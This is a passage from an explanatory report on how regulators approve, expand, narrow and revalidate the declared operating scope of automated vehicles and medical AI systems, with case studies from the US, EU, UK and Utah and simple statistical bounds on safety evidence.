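Companies object that the government is punishing them for speech. They argue that if a doctor may lawfully use a device on children, its maker should be free to tell the doctor truthfully how well it works on them. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York accepted a version of this argument and overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted a sleep drug for unapproved conditions. The court found that the government had prosecuted him for his speech itself.

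Facteau and Fabian made a similar argument and lost. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Boston held that prosecutors had used the company's statements as evidence of what the implant was for, which the First Amendment allows. The distinction is thin, since the sales pitch affects the outcome either way. But it does let the government consider other evidence, such as the implant's design, which a company can't easily call speech.

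The government's underlying worry is that a company free to promote any lawful use could obtain authorisation for an easy one and then advertise the hard ones without adequate evidence. The maker of the bleeding detector might run it on 40 children's scans from one hospital and truthfully report that it found 18 of 20 bleeds. That is a sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could easily be below 75%, and the company would have little reason to pay for a larger study. However, a ban on such claims would keep this result from doctors who already use the program on children, and they would be better off with it than with no evidence.

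The FDA moved towards a compromise in guidance it completed in January 2025. Companies may share scientific information about unapproved uses with health professionals if it is truthful, scientifically sound and comes with enough context to judge it, but they still may not use it as an advertisement.

### Tesla's marketing in California

California licenses car manufacturers and dealers, and it can suspend a licence over misleading advertising whether or not anybody gets hurt. In 2022 the state's DMV brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge found against Tesla in 2025 and recommended suspending its licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding that December but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension.

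Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the DMV dropped the suspension, announcing that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The case had lasted more than three years and changed two names. Tesla lost no sales, and drivers could still switch the system on in all the same places.

NHTSA had also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it thought led drivers to believe they were not in control. Other manufacturers used words like "assist" and "team". There is limited evidence that names cause misuse. One of the plaintiffs' experts in Benavides admitted that she had no empirical data showing that "Autopilot" confused people. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. If the same share of owners of the two million recalled cars believed this,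 that would be about 140,000 owners.

Tesla's marketing cost the company far more in the Florida case, where it helped the plaintiffs win $200 million in punitive damages. A developer deciding how to describe its product probably has more to fear from a jury than from an advertising regulator.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility according to who is driving. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally, without a human monitoring it, in the places and circumstances it is meant for. A company must then answer for how the vehicle drives. While the authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as running a red light. That person becomes responsible again after the vehicle signals them to take over and the time allowed for doing so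 has passed.

If an authorised vehicle drives badly or breaks the conditions of its authorisation, the regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. Victims don't have to wait for the result. Under a 2018 Act, the vehicle's insurer compensates them first, whereas Benavides's family was still in court seven years after the crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

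The Act does much less about systems like Autopilot. Because Autopilot needs a driver to watch the road, it couldn't qualify as self-driving, and McGee would have remained responsible for everything the car did. Parliament dealt with such systems mainly by regulating how they are marketed. The Act lets the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles and makes it an offence to mislead people into thinking that an ordinary vehicle can drive itself. This resembles California's approach but adds criminal penalties. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

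### The Stay in Your Lane bill

Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, have proposed a more direct rule. The U.S. Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025), numbered S. 3536, would make manufacturers responsible for keeping a driving system inside its operational design domain (ODD). The bill is barely three pages long, and its main clauses are these:

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| It covers systems that control both steering and speed on a sustained basis | Autopilot and Super Cruise would be included, as well as robotaxis |
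| The manufacturer defines the ODD as the conditions in which the system "is designed to function safely" | NHTSA would not choose or approve the limits |
| "Safely" means presenting "no more than an inconsequential risk" | There is no number and no comparison with human drivers |
| The manufacturer must ensure that the system doesn't operate outside its ODD | A warning in the manual would no longer be enough |
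| The manufacturer must send NHTSA a declaration of the ODD and publish exactly the same text | It couldn't tell regulators one thing and customers another |
| Civil penalties apply to operation outside the ODD | The penalty clause doesn't mention the declaration |
| For recalls, the duties to define, submit and enforce the ODD count as safety standards | NHTSA could seek a recall over a bad declaration |

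If the bill had been law in 2019 and Tesla had declared the limits it gave in its manual, Autopilot could not have steered McGee's car along Card Sound Road. The Level 2 label would not have helped Tesla, since the bill also covers systems that a human supervises.

It is less clear whether the bill would stop a manufacturer from declaring too broad a scope. Tesla could have avoided the geofence by declaring "any road with visible lane markings". The only obstacle would have been the requirement that Autopilot be designed to function safely on all of those roads, and the bill wouldn't have required Tesla to submit evidence that it was. NHTSA would have had to challenge the declaration later, probably after some crashes.

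The agency would also have to work out what "inconsequential" means. Suppose two million cars each drive 5,000 miles a year on such a system, at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to that of ordinary American driving:

$$2{,}000{,}000\times5{,}000\times\frac{1.09}{100{,}000{,}000}=109\ \text{deaths a year}$$

Nobody would call 109 deaths inconsequential, so on a strict reading a system as safe as an ordinary driver would have no lawful ODD. On a looser reading, based on the risk of a single trip, almost any system would pass. The word "designed" is also a problem, because a manufacturer could say it had designed the system to be safe on country roads even if the system turned out not to be.

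The product in the earlier example, which causes 140 harms a year, could go on causing all of them if its developer declared the hard conditions as well as the easy ones, until NHTSA proved that it wasn't safe in the hard ones. The bill would therefore be hardest on manufacturers that admit their limits. Lawsuits would discourage such broad declarations, since a company that had publicly declared rural roads safe could hardly blame a driver for using the system on one. Congress could discourage them further by requiring evidence with each declaration and setting a maximum risk for each condition.

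The duty to "ensure" may also be stricter than necessary. A robotaxi that pulls over in unexpectedly heavy rain is still operating outside its ODD until it stops. The bill makes no allowance for this, though NHTSA could presumably decide not to penalise it.

The senators introduced the bill on 17 December 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

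### How authorities find out

All of these rules depend on someone discovering the use outside the declared scope. NHTSA relies heavily on manufacturers, which must report certain crashes involving driving automation. Of the 956 crashes it reviewed for the Autopilot investigation, 510 came from a single year of these reports. Owners' complaints were a source of information for only 12 of the 467 crashes it found relevant. Drivers who crash while ignoring the manual have little reason to tell a regulator.

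Manufacturers don't hear about every crash either. Tesla's cars can send crash data over the mobile network, but only if there is a signal and the antenna has survived. Tesla mostly receives data when the crash set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes. A company that collects more data will therefore report more crashes, and can look more dangerous than a competitor that collects less.

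The reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA began to examine delays in Tesla's crash reports, which Tesla attributed to a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025). In the Benavides case, Tesla denied having crash data that the plaintiffs wanted, but an outside expert retrieved them. Tesla said its denial was a mistake, but the judge called its violations "willful" and sanctioned the company in October 2025, Electrek reports.

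Even complete crash reports wouldn't show how common use outside the scope is. A hundred crashes outside the scope could come from one million trips with a risk of one in 10,000, or from ten million trips with a tenth of that risk. In the first case the regulator should worry mainly about how dangerous the use is, and in the second about how many people do it. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator needs logs of trips on which nothing went wrong. A car that can identify the type of road it is on could easily record this, but the manufacturer would hold the data, and the regulator would have to ask for them.

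Inspectors can find some problems without waiting for a crash, as NHTSA's testers did when they covered the cabin camera. In medicine, authorities often learn of off-label promotion from employees. In the Acclarent case, a former sales representative sued under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. She knew what the company told surgeons, information that no adverse-event report would have contained.

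For high-risk systems in the EU, deployers will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and the authorities can ask for them. Six months may be too short to reveal a pattern in hiring, since a company might fill only a few posts in that time. Deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. But an employer is unlikely to tell applicants that it ranks them with a chatbot if the chatbot's provider has forbidden this use, and an applicant who just gets a rejection email has no reason to complain about an AI system.

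## Changing the declared scope after approval

An authority approves one version of a system for one declared scope. The certificate's wording stays the same afterward, but the evidence behind it may no longer apply if the developer retrains the model or starts selling it for more uses. This can also happen when the developer changes nothing but the conditions in which the system is used change, as when a city allows rental scooters or a hospital lowers the radiation dose of its scans and gets noisier images.

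A developer knows about its own changes in advance, so an authority can require it to seek approval before making them. The EU and California require permission each time a company expands a driving system's scope, while the FDA can authorise a list of changes to a medical device before the company makes any of them.

### Adding a city to an EU type approval

Suppose the robotaxi company has EU type approval for Munich and wants to add Lyon. Ciuffo and colleagues say that the approval has to change whenever new locations join the operational design domain (ODD). The process would go roughly like this:

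1. The company compares Lyon's streets, weather and traffic rules with its existing evidence and fills any gaps, for example by testing the cars beside tram lines.
2. It asks the approval authority to amend the type approval.
3. The authority judges whether the evidence holds for Lyon and may require complementary tests.
4. Once the authority has amended the approval, Lyon is part of the ODD.
5. French transport authorities may still set conditions for the taxi service as a whole, but they shouldn't repeat or contradict the EU's assessment of the car.

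After the fourth step, Ciuffo and colleagues see no need for further tests of the car's driving in Lyon.

How often a company needs an amendment depends on how it defined its operational design domain (ODD). If it limited the ODD to Munich, each new suburb requires an amendment. If it declared all German streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, it could expand to Hamburg without one, but it would have needed evidence for Hamburg from the start.

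Sometimes a third party changes the ODD. The owner of a car park can move a wall or rebuild a ramp while automated cars are using it. The European Commission therefore requires the operating manual for automated valet parking to include a process for assessing planned changes of this kind.

### Expanding a driverless service in California

Under California's 2026 regulations, a company must test a car with a driver in it and then without one before deploying it commercially. Inside Global Tech puts the minimum for a light vehicle at 100,000 miles in total. A company with a permit must have it modified for any of seven kinds of change, ranging from the level of automation to the days of operation, so a company with a permit for weekdays can't add Sundays without a modification.

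California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that, for driverless testing, the company must support its application with data from its operations, and that approval restarts the permit's two-year term. The department had also proposed requiring heavy-truck manufacturers to submit every specific route. It dropped this requirement after manufacturers objected that the list would be hard to maintain as fleets grew, and will rely more on the safety case and on data from the road.

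A company that charges passengers for driverless rides needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission as well as the DMV. The DMV approved the new areas in Waymo's latest expansion in 2025, before it adopted the current regulations, and the commission approved them on 14 August 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). They cover the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border.

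The commission's review took nearly seven months. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (2026), says the commission asked Waymo for more detail on children travelling alone and on what the cars would do in a power cut. Waymo replied in May. These questions are about the service more than the driving, since a car that drives well could still leave a twelve-year-old at the wrong address.

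Waymo had yet to begin service in either Sacramento or San Diego, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026). Waymo doesn't have to start everywhere at once, and said it would expand gradually, with San Diego next. By expanding gradually, it can find local problems in each city while it has few cars on the road there.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

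Medical software would be slow to improve if a company needed a new 510(k) clearance for every significant update. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise predetermined change control plans. A company submits a plan with its application and can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

The FDA's guidance asks for three parts. Take the program that flags suspected bleeding in adults' head scans, whose maker wants to retrain it on more scans and support a new scanner:

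| Part of the plan | What it must explain | For the bleeding detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change the company intends to make | Retrain to reduce false alarms; accept images from one more scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each update | Test on 1,000 new scans from five hospitals, and release only if sensitivity stays above a fixed figure |
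| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Fewer false alarms might come with more missed faint bleeds |

If an update fails the prescribed tests, the company can't release it under the plan. A change that isn't listed in the plan goes through the usual procedure, which may require a new submission.

A plan can do very little to widen the indications for use. Under the guidance, changes must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep it within its indications, with limited exceptions such as making it compatible with another piece of equipment. The company couldn't use a plan to extend its bleeding detector from adults to children. Even a new camera can be a large change. Digital Diagnostics got weaker results with a handheld camera.

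Small losses can also add up if a plan compares each update only with the previous version. Suppose it lets sensitivity fall by up to one percentage point per update. A program that starts at 87% could be at 81% after six updates, each of which passed. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA reviewed prevents this. Similarly, when a company cites the device as a predicate for a new product, Congress allows the FDA to compare that product only with the version from before any changes under the plan.

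| | EU type approval | California permit | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A new location joins the ODD | One of seven kinds of change | The company wants freedom to make future changes |
| When the authority decides | Before the expansion | Before the expansion | Once, before any of the changes |
| Who checks the result | The authority, perhaps with more tests | The DMV, and the utilities commission for paid rides | The company, using tests the FDA has accepted |
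| Can it widen the scope? | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

The FDA's method suits changes when a company can describe in advance how it will test their effects. Nobody could have described such a test for a city whose problems they didn't yet know.

### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying another approach, in which a company starts under close supervision and earns more independence. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments. The declared scope covers only adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne, and the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

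| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Checks a weekly sample |

Reports differ on how prescriptions are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes review by one physician in the first stage and weekly checks in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two physicians approving each early prescription, a monthly review of a 10% sample later on, and a review of every case with a side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

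What would 100 or 500 cases without a serious error show? As with the driving tests, a clean record of n independent cases gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors, p:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last two columns give the chance that a system with a known error rate would get through without a serious error.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound | If the true rate is 1 in 100 | If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
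|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |

Five hundred clean cases would therefore be good evidence against a rate of 1%, but little evidence for or against a rate of 0.1%. If Nolla treated 50,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean 300 serious errors. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage may include about 500 more patients, which would bring the total to 600 and lower the bound to 0.5%.

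The bounds also assume that somebody notices every serious error. If the reviewing physicians notice only four in five, finding none in 500 cases gives a bound of about 0.75%. The physicians see much the same photographs and answers that the AI receives, so they might overlook a skin cancer that the photographs don't show clearly.

Adverse events are a weak test of the AI in the first stage, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. The agreement rate is a better test, but 100 cases are too few to measure it precisely. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be just over 10%. A single rate also counts a disagreement about which cream works better the same as one that could injure someone. The state would learn more by asking the physicians to grade each disagreement by severity.

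So far the stages change only how closely physicians supervise the AI, while the patients and treatments stay the same. To widen the scope, Nolla would have to amend its proposal, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign the amendment. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL he hopes the program will eventually open to patients aged 13 and over. Results from the 500 adults would give the state some evidence about the treatments but little about whether 13-year-olds answer the questionnaire accurately, so the count should start again for them.

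Utah's permission also doesn't settle whether the system complies with federal law, because a state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA authorisation before the pilot began.

### Evidence for narrowing a scope

A certifier should be able to remove conditions from a scope as well as add them. The most obvious reason to remove one is incident reports, including those that manufacturers must file under Regulation 185. With software, a certifier needn't always wait for a statistically convincing number of incidents. One human driver entering a closed lane is little evidence about other drivers, but if a robotaxi does it, the rest of its fleet may repeat the mistake wherever a closure looks similar, because they all run the same software.

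Drift in the inputs can give a warning before anyone is hurt. If a clinic's retinal program normally rejects the photographs of 4% of patients, about 20 rejections in the next 500 patients would be ordinary, while 34 would be more than three standard deviations above that. The company and the clinic should agree on the alarm level beforehand, because afterwards it is easy to find a harmless explanation for any number. An alarm should start an investigation, which may find only a dirty lens.

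New road users can make a declaration out of date without any fault in the self-driving car. An operational design domain (ODD) that lists pedestrians and cyclists may omit scooters travelling at 25 km/h on the pavement. When a city licenses a scooter company, the car operator could keep its cars away from the busiest scooter routes until it has tested them there.

Clinical practice can also change after approval. IDx-DR's yearly screening interval relies on retinopathy progressing slowly, but some newer diabetes drugs lower blood sugar quickly, which can temporarily make the disease worse. A year may become too long for some patients to wait between screenings, even if the program detects the disease as well as ever.

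In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a related worry about an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. It warned that patients who keep refilling a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The board objected to the program's design, which an authority can reconsider without waiting for injuries. The state did include board members in planning the Nolla pilot.

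### Taking Waymo off the freeways

*Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026) reported that the California DMV had banned Waymo from freeways. The ban came only three months after the utilities commission approved an expansion that included freeways. It removed one type of road and left Waymo's service on city streets running.

When Cruise, another robotaxi company, had a serious crash in San Francisco in 2023, the DMV suspended its driverless permits altogether. Under the 2026 regulations, the department can instead limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather it operates in when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Officials may act sooner if they can restrict part of a service without closing all of it. But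 a partial restriction works only if it matches the fault. City streets also have roadworks, so the freeway order protects the people working there only if Waymo's cars handle those sites better or drive slowly enough to stop.

Waymo should have to show that it has fixed the specific problem before it returns. Ordinary freeway driving would be a poor way to do this. To show a failure rate below 1%, the company would need to handle 299 active closures without a failure. If one freeway trip in 500 encounters a closure, that would take about 150,000 trips. Waymo could stage 299 varied closures on a test track much sooner, without putting road workers at risk.

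### When a new version needs the evidence again

Developers update software far more often than they change its scope. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis driving 200 miles a day each covers about nine million miles in a month. If the company releases a new version every month, a month without a death shows only that the version's death rate is below about 33 per 100 million miles, roughly 30 times the American average. The company therefore has to rely on evidence from earlier versions and argue that it still applies after the update.

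With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a changed line of code affects. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, so a company that teaches its cars to recognise roadworks might make them slightly worse at recognising cyclists. The company should repeat the safety tests for the whole scope after retraining, even if it meant to improve only one part.

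Some updates don't need a new clinical trial. If the company changes the wording on a screen, it needs to check that staff still understand the result. If it retrains the model for the same patients and camera, it needs to repeat the accuracy tests, which it can often do with stored images. If it adds a new camera or age group, it needs new data, because the old images can't show how the program performs with it.

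When a company compares two versions on the same stored images, experts need to review only the images on which the versions disagree. If the old and new bleeding detectors agree on 9,920 of 10,000 stored scans, reviewing the other 80 is enough to show which is more accurate on that collection. The stored scans must still resemble those of current patients, and developers shouldn't test too many versions on them. Suppose a company tries 20 versions that are all below the required standard, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An assessor can guard against this by keeping some test cases that the developer never sees.

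The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, much as the FDA does with its plans. An unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. The provider must therefore make the first judgement about whether a retrained model still complies, and it can hardly know without repeating at least some of the tests.

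A customer of a general-purpose model may not control when the model is updated. The hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters tested one version on its own notes, and the provider may replace that version a few months later. If the provider allows it, the hospital can stay on the tested version until it has run the new one on the same notes. The pharmacist has already worked out the correct medicines for those cases, so the second test should take much less work than the first. But providers eventually withdraw old versions. A hospital that hasn't finished testing by then has to either use an untested model or go back to writing the letters by hand.
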